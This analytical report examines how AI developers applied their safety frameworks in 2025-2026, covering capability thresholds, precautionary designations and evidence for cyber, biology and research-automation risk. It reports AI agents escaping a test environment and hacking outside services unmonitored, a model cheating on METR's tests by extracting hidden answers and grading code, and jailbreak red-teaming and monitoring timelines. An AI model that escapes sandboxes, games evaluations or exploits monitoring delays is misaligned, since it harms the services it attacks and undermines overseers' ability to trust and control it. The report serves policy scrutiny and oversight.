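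Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. When it introduced the safeguards, 5.2% worked on security or closely related tasks.

The security measures were meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. They did not have to stop attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's. Anthropic reasoned that a model below CBRN-4 should not add much to what these attackers can already do. The case for ASL-3 security therefore depends partly on the weaker evidence used to rule out ASL-4. It also assumes that a state that stole the weights would keep them from less capable groups.

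The policy also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. The requirement for a second person's approval makes theft harder for an insider acting alone, but the standard did not require Anthropic to show that it could stop sophisticated insiders.

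### The earlier promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, accused Anthropic of weakening one of its original commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had argued that safety measures written immediately for distant future models would soon be out of date, so it would define each level before reaching the one below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4.

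An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, "ASL" had referred to a set of safeguards and no longer to a kind of model. The company also said that policy changes went through a defined process that included board approval. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true of CBRN-4, but the policy still left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and that the current policy did not contain them.

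Anthropic had dropped that part of the promise openly, though not prominently. In the change log for version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, the company said it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into a single series of levels, so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Obsolete later corrected its article to say that a document linked from Anthropic's website discussed the change, although the site's main version history did not highlight it.

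Anthropic's reason has some merit. A model can be close to a dangerous level in biology and far from one in automated research, so giving the whole model a single level makes little sense. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't publish separate warning tests for each threshold. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic had already warned that its next models might need ASL-3 safeguards when it dropped the commitment, and it released a model under ASL-3 less than two months later.

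A reader of Obsolete's article on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it *reached* ASL-3, since it was only *treating* Opus 4 as if the model had reached that level. Anthropic did not answer in the discussion, and its replies to Obsolete did not rely on this distinction.

The reader's point is correct if the promise is read literally. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, so nobody could show that the promise's condition had been met. But this reading would make the promise nearly useless, because a company could avoid the duty indefinitely by applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and never finishing its assessment. It would also conflict with the reasoning behind the precaution. If stronger safeguards are required because a model might have crossed a threshold, the same possibility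 should be enough to require preparation for the next level.

The distinction matters less for judging whether Anthropic broke its policy in May 2025, because the policy no longer included the promise by then. The stronger criticism is that a company can withdraw a commitment shortly before it becomes inconvenient. Another participant in the forum discussion said that Anthropic had also weakened its security requirements about a week before the release, and someone replied that this was the more significant retreat.

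Dropping the promise also meant that outsiders could not compare Opus 4's results with thresholds set before the results were known, because Anthropic had not published warning tests for ASL-4. They had to accept a judgement based partly on questions with no clear pass mark and on one specialist's report.

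## OpenAI's precautionary High and Critical designations

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards when the company could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's framework allows this precaution but does not require it. OpenAI has still taken it each time its models first neared a new threshold. It did so for the High threshold in biology in July 2025, the High threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026, and the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026.

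### High capability in biology

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and, by its own later account, described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. A month later, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry. It did not have definitive evidence that the agent could give novices the help the threshold describes.

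OpenAI's 2026 safeguards against biological misuse begin with training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower model checks them and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also ban users who repeatedly make dangerous requests, and it gives vetted life-science organizations wider access. Like Anthropic, it worries less about a single answer getting past these safeguards than about repeated, tailored help.

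OpenAI has since applied the designation to successive models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) treats that model as High in biology, as OpenAI had treated the one before it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still describes the designation as precautionary. The table shows the four tests OpenAI used to judge whether Astra had reached the High threshold.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
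|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four thresholds are roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. The fourth, 80% for tacit knowledge, is the experts' joint score when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. These thresholds are demanding: Anthropic had used the experts' average of 22.1% for the virology questions, so a model scoring 25% would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

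OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse can look less capable than it is. This adjustment decides Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or partly refused 16, for an adjusted score of 54. The adjustment is generous, but leaving out the refused questions would still give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra would fall below the mark only if it did much worse on the questions it refused than on the ones it answered.

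OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and the unpublished protocols because it thinks both may have become too easy. That would leave two tests with conflicting results. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials may change its conclusion.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests on versions of Astra before release. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test with refusals excluded, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but did slightly worse than OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two other tests. The results support OpenAI's view that Astra knows a great deal of virology, but they don't show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

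OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, which includes being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four tests of skills related to biological design, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. Astra came closest in predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would package successfully, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so there was no sign of a jump in ability. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set.

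### High capability in cybersecurity

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them.

OpenAI warned publicly about this risk before it had designated any model High in cybersecurity. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 10 December 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving at this rate and said it was already preparing. The rise of 49 percentage points in three months made this forecast reasonable, although a score on practice targets doesn't show that a model can attack real ones.

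In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A month later GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level. By September the company had retired the capture-the-flag exercise and another test it had used for High, because models had become too good at both.

OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber capability also cover its own use of a model. Besides securing the weights and preventing misuse by customers, OpenAI has to guard against harmful actions by the model itself before employees can use it on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI explained that a model could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk if it could act alone for long periods and get around sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) or monitoring.

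In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A precautionary rule can't help when nobody suspects that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's underestimate also left it without the monitoring that might have revealed the error.

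### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI was testing Astra in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra was not involved. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of strong coding and cybersecurity results that it could not rule out Critical capability. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI acted without waiting for a firmer finding. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Work on Astra could continue only where it already met the new security requirements.

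The update of 18 August covers both Astra and the response to the Hugging Face attack, so its two pauses are easy to confuse. In one, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. On 1 September OpenAI said this pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and had included some of Astra's training. The other pause resulted from restrictions announced on 7 August in response to Astra's own test results. Many Astra jobs were still idle on 18 August because of those restrictions, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

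Accounts of Astra's status on that day differ. Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk. In its own post that day, OpenAI cited only "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold, and it did not announce a firm finding until two weeks later. OpenAI's duties under its framework depend partly on whether it has found that a model is Critical or only suspects it.

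OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra met the threshold to concluding that it did in less than four weeks. The finding caused no further delay because OpenAI had built the safeguards while still testing.

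### The evidence that Astra is Critical

A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI's best-known result, is weaker evidence than it seems. In this test, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. It gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. Because the flaws were already public, Astra could have learned about them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead.

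To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it also found two zero-days. These results are better evidence because Astra couldn't have memorized flaws that weren't yet public.

The table compares the two models on four other tests.

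| Test | Who ran it | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how 262 programs work without their source code | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack exercises, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

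These results show a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, but such an improvement does not by itself make a model Critical. OpenAI compares Astra's biology scores with pass marks, whereas its account of the cyber results relies mainly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol and on expert judgement.

The experts' own tests come closest to the definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Staff supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or tell the model where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on a well-protected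 operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

However, two targets are not "many". If Astra were equally likely to succeed against every similar target, its two successes in two attempts would be consistent with a success rate as low as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. OpenAI says it ran "several" such assessments but describes only these two. If Astra failed on others, the evidence is weaker than two successes in two attempts would suggest.

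Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, provided the system card's outside evidence on cyber capability, which supports part of OpenAI's finding. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges labelled Elite.

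Irregular's result is compatible with OpenAI's, although the two appear to conflict. Failing seven times out of seven is consistent with a success rate of up to about 35%, so a model that succeeds against roughly a quarter to a third of the hardest targets could have produced both sets of results. The test conditions also differed. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and, in the browser test, more than 40 hours in total.

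Although a 25% success rate would be low for a reliable tool, it would be high for a weapon because an attacker can try many targets. OpenAI's finding is therefore reasonable, though it depends on how many systems count as "many" and on internal tests that outsiders can't check. OpenAI is withholding the product names and attack details because the flaws may still be unfixed. It has reported the flaws to the companies responsible, which could eventually confirm them.

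### Safeguards at the Critical level

At the Critical level, OpenAI also needed safeguards during the model's development. The safeguards described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) include encrypting saved copies of the model and requiring it to pass a set of alignment tests before employees can use it. For an initial period after that, OpenAI restricts which staff can use Astra for coding.

OpenAI's monitoring system checks the model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the highest-priority alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An attack could therefore continue for about an hour. That is quick compared with the many hours Astra spent on the browser and operating system, but slow if a model has already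 found a way out and only needs to copy a password.

For customers, OpenAI strengthened the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around this training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks are meant to catch what gets through. Four private companies tried to break the combined safeguards and found no cyber jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has since dealt with them.

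OpenAI also monitors the released model for harmful actions that no user requested. This monitoring doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through its main interface, OpenAI can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

These precautions hinder people defending computer systems. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. But at release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI acknowledged the loss to defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

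### When safeguard work has to begin

At the High level, OpenAI acted in line with its framework's clause that safeguard work starts once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. It announced its biology preparations a month before releasing ChatGPT agent and its cybersecurity preparations two months before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases, the safeguards had to be ready by a release date that OpenAI controlled.

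The clause is harder to satisfy for Critical cyber capability because the safeguards have to be ready when the model reaches the threshold, which may happen during training. They weren't ready on 7 August. OpenAI had to stop work that didn't meet its new controls, and eleven days later it was still moving jobs to more secure systems. It had started some of this security work in July because of the Hugging Face attack, not because it expected Astra to be Critical.

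That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise. The clause doesn't specify how probable a crossing must be to count as "likely", and Astra may have improved faster than anyone expected. But OpenAI had warned in December that cyber skills were rising quickly, and by the following summer it had designated several models High. It could have treated crossing the next threshold as likely before tests of a finished or nearly finished model suggested that the model had crossed it.

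OpenAI is taking more time over the Critical level in biology. It has begun writing four attack scenarios and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on what to test and which safeguards to consider. No model has yet passed any of its current Critical biology tests, so OpenAI is preparing early, which is the purpose of the clause.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

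Forlini describes the framework's guideline to "halt further development" at the Critical level as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold. In August, OpenAI told Axios that it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. Some training and testing of the model continued under the stricter controls, as did smaller experiments on other models. If the guideline applied from 7 August and required all development of the model to stop, OpenAI did not follow it.

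OpenAI could argue that the guideline did not yet apply, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and the framework has no rule that treats this as crossing the threshold. By the time it made a finding, it considered the safeguards sufficient. This is a fair reading of the text, but it means a precautionary Critical designation brings stronger safeguards without the stop that should come before them. The stop would be most useful during this period, when the company knows least about what the model can do.

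The argument is weaker for the passage on models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. Such models need additional safeguards during development, whether or not anyone has made a finding. This passage probably applied to Astra by 7 August. OpenAI met the passage's terms reasonably well from then on, since it immediately imposed new controls and stopped the work that did not comply.

OpenAI could also argue that a halt has to last only until the company has *specified* a standard. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and was applying them to Astra. If those requirements were the Critical standard, work that met them could go ahead. But the April 2025 framework describes security controls and gives examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI's posts on Astra list individual measures without setting out a general standard for Critical. Outsiders therefore can't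 tell when OpenAI completed the standard or whether the work that continued met it.

The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* anticipated a version of this problem, objecting that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In August, OpenAI could decide for itself which controls were strict enough to end a halt.

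OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It did not mention the halt guideline in any of its three posts between 7 August and 1 September. The available evidence suggests that the August steps served the guideline's purpose of keeping a dangerous model from advancing without adequate protection, but were not a halt in the ordinary sense. Still, according to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

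### The promised rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it expected, though it did not promise, to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not do so. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it then judged and released the model under the old text.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to reflect future models' abilities and the settings in which they work, and planned to involve outside organizations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI did not say whether the new version would require precaution when tests are inconclusive.

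OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite by late September. On 22 September it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card and treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity under the existing categories. OpenAI published its governance framework on legal requirements in May, before the announcement. It is unclear whether the stage-by-stage safety review that OpenAI described later is the promised rewrite or only part of it.

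The April 2025 text is therefore still the best guide to how OpenAI must treat a borderline result, and it leaves the choice to the company. A revision could turn OpenAI's August 2026 practice into a rule by requiring Critical safeguards whenever the company can't rule out Critical capability. It would also have to specify which work may continue in the meantime, since OpenAI's practice differed most from its written guideline on that point.

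## AI research capability when tests no longer settle the question

Testers can find out in a few hours whether a model can exploit a known security flaw, but they need longer to find out whether it could do a researcher's job for a year or speed up a whole company's research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automating AI research, because a model that passed them might speed up AI progress so much that developers could no longer find and fix new dangers in time. As models have become too capable for short tests to settle the question, developers have had to rely on staff opinions and on their own rate of progress.

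### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

Each company describes the danger in two ways, as a job the model could take over and as a rate of progress.

| Policy | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Dramatically accelerates growth in effective compute |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve |
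| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Fully automates any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold for self-improvement, called High, which a model meets if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. High requires only stronger security, while Critical brings in the same halt guideline as for cyberattacks. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and says a fivefold speed-up would cut such a step to four weeks.

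A company progressing at three times its old rate would therefore exceed Anthropic's speed threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. The same model can also meet one kind of definition but not the other. It might triple the pace of research while people still choose every project. Or it might be able to replace any junior researcher but add little speed, because the company has too few chips to run more experiments.

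Google requires safeguards at these levels before external release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Using a model to build its successor would presumably count as high-risk internal use, so the exemption for further development may matter less than it seems.

### How Anthropic's tests ran out

Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its AI research thresholds by showing that the model failed at much easier work. This method stopped working with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

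Anthropic built a set of tasks from scaled-down versions of its own researchers' projects. It set a conservative threshold of 0.6 and was confident that any model scoring lower could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. It also passed the thresholds on most of a second set of tasks, where models try to improve machine-learning code. On one of these, it sped up a program for training a small language model by a factor of 16.5. A fourfold speedup would take an expert four to eight hours. It fell short on the largest task, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which Anthropic expected to take a person about 40 hours.

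A score above 0.6 only required Anthropic to look more closely. The tasks resemble work that a junior researcher might do in a day, but the job also involves choosing what to do next, working with colleagues and keeping a project on track for weeks.

Three months later Claude Opus 4.6 passed the marks on most of the machine-learning tasks too, and Anthropic decided to stop using them. In one task, models speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work) and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast, so whether Opus 4.6 fell well below or well above a week of expert work depended on the scaffold.

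Opus 4.6 still narrowly failed an easier test. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems from the harder part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the pass mark was 22.5. Anthropic used this test to check for a lower level of ability, so a model that passes the research tasks should pass it too. The model's failure suggests that the tests don't form a single scale on which a model moves steadily towards the threshold.

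Longer tests would help, but they are slow to build and check. To compare a model with people on a three-month project, testers would have to pay people to spend three months on it, and a newer model might be released before they finished.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic turned to its own employees, who were already using the models for research. It changed the survey between the two models.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
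|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 18 staff, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16 staff, including people from general research and maintenance roles |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more likely than not that, within three months and with better tools, it could replace an entry-level researcher? |
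| First answers | None said yes | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Self-reported gain in productivity | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Mark set in advance | Fewer than half say yes, and median productivity is below 3× | None |
| Risk report for the model | No | Yes |

The median gain of 100% means twice the output, so Opus 4.5 was within the 3× limit. The mean gain of 220% means 3.2× the output, so the model would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic had chosen the mean. The median is the usual choice when a few people give very high answers, but those people may have learned to use the model before their colleagues did. If so, their answers better predict what everyone will soon get from it.

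Five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers suggesting that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, checked this reasoning. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five respondents never directly answered the question, and that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Every respondent could have believed there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 would soon replace a junior researcher without changing the result. Because the survey can't distinguish a 1% chance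 from a 49% chance, it isn't enough for a developer that means to act at a 5% chance of danger.

METR also thought the wording might have pushed answers down. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could have had a similar effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

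Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but most of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it can't show that the survey was an adequate basis for the decision.

### The risk report as a precaution

Once a model reached the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security and a reasoned case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Both models already had ASL-3 security.

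Anthropic did not write a full case for Opus 4.5. It had published one for Claude Opus 4, and an initial check found that the newer model misbehaved less often, so the company strongly believed it could make an equally good one. It promised to write such reports for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable. For Opus 4.6, it said it was in a "gray zone" and published a Sabotage Risk Report within days of the launch. It compared this step to its precautionary use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

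This was a sensible response. Once Anthropic had written the report, it had done what the policy required above the threshold, so a mistaken finding would have changed little. But Anthropic could take this precaution only because the threshold required just a report and security it had already built. The next research threshold in the same policy required at least enough security to keep a state from stealing the model, which a report can't provide.

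### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an outside tester with its own tasks, had similar trouble. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

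When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. In others it made early submissions with hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it.

| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
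|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

How the tester scores cheating can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model attempts the ten longest tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester drops the five attempts. The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks at 30% but longer at 60% or 80%, in which case the tester has to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks in the test.

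Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a research threshold, since a researcher who fakes results doesn't advance the research. But it gives a cautious developer only a lower bound on the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly without one.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, particularly because Critical requires fully automated research. But it leaves open whether the model met the High threshold, and it depends on general evidence, much as Anthropic's findings did.

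### The twofold yardstick

Since rewriting its policy in 2026, Anthropic has put more weight on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. The threshold is reached when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, so that a company makes two years of ordinary progress in one.

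A measure like this can't saturate the way a test can, but it is slow to reveal a change. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index, and each score is uncertain by 2 points either way. If progress doubles in speed, after three months the newest model is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which is hard to tell from noise. After a year the gap is 10 points, which is obvious, but the company has been over the threshold that whole time.

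In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold, because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and Anthropic saw no AI-driven acceleration dramatic enough to qualify. Two months later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more. That minimum is below the twofold mark, but the estimate doesn't rule out 2×.

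By then METR was partway through an 11-week investigation, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

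This result is borderline. AI's own contribution was a speed-up of about 1.45× if it caused just over half of the extra progress, and 1.9× if it caused all of it, both below 2×. But if the true acceleration was 2.8×, AI would need to have caused only 56% of the extra progress to exceed 2×.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, since METR's earlier research found that people are poor judges of such gains. Even if their estimate is right, whole projects may speed up much less. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest to waiting for experiments to run, the project goes only about 1.85 times as fast. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted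 the analysis of bottlenecks.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a regulatory filing that it had determined the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports both statements and argues that they are compatible, because the system card concerns one model, while the filing relies on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

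Zinner's reading is fair, and relying on a forecast partly makes up for how slow the measure is. It also makes the finding harder to check, since outsiders can't compare it with the results of any model they can use. Anthropic may even have been late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

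### Google's argument from its own progress

For AI research, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, Google doesn't expect outsiders to put in significantly more effort than its own staff, so it counts its own research progress as evidence alongside tests. If Google is right, what its researchers achieve with a model is close to the most that anyone could.

This has much in its favor. Google's researchers have strong reasons to get as much help from a model as they can, and they use it on real projects that last for months. Google also expects acceleration to come more from models built into a company's working methods than from a model alone. Someone who stole the weights would not get those methods.

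But a rival that worked no harder than Google could still find a better way to use a similar model. One of Anthropic's two scaffolds for Opus 4.6 more than doubled the other's performance on the kernel task.

Slow progress can also have causes unrelated to the model, such as a shortage of chips or staff who haven't yet changed how they work. A model that has just finished training has no track record. As written, Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development, so Google can use its own progress to confirm that a model has reached the level, but not to predict that it will. It would need tests or forecasts for that.

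A sharp acceleration in Google's research would therefore be strong evidence that its models have reached the threshold, if the company can exclude other causes. But a new model might have reached the threshold even if research hasn't accelerated. Google rightly uses its research progress to supplement tests, but it doesn't explain which should prevail when they conflict.

### Developers as their own judges

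Under all these methods, a company judges itself using evidence that only it holds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the research threshold and "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees". He thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct but that the system for deciding had broken down, though he considered every other developer's system worse.

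The company's staff have an interest in the answer, since a finding of danger can delay their own work. METR's criticisms show how that interest could affect a result without anyone being dishonest, through choices about what to ask, whom to ask and whom to ask again.

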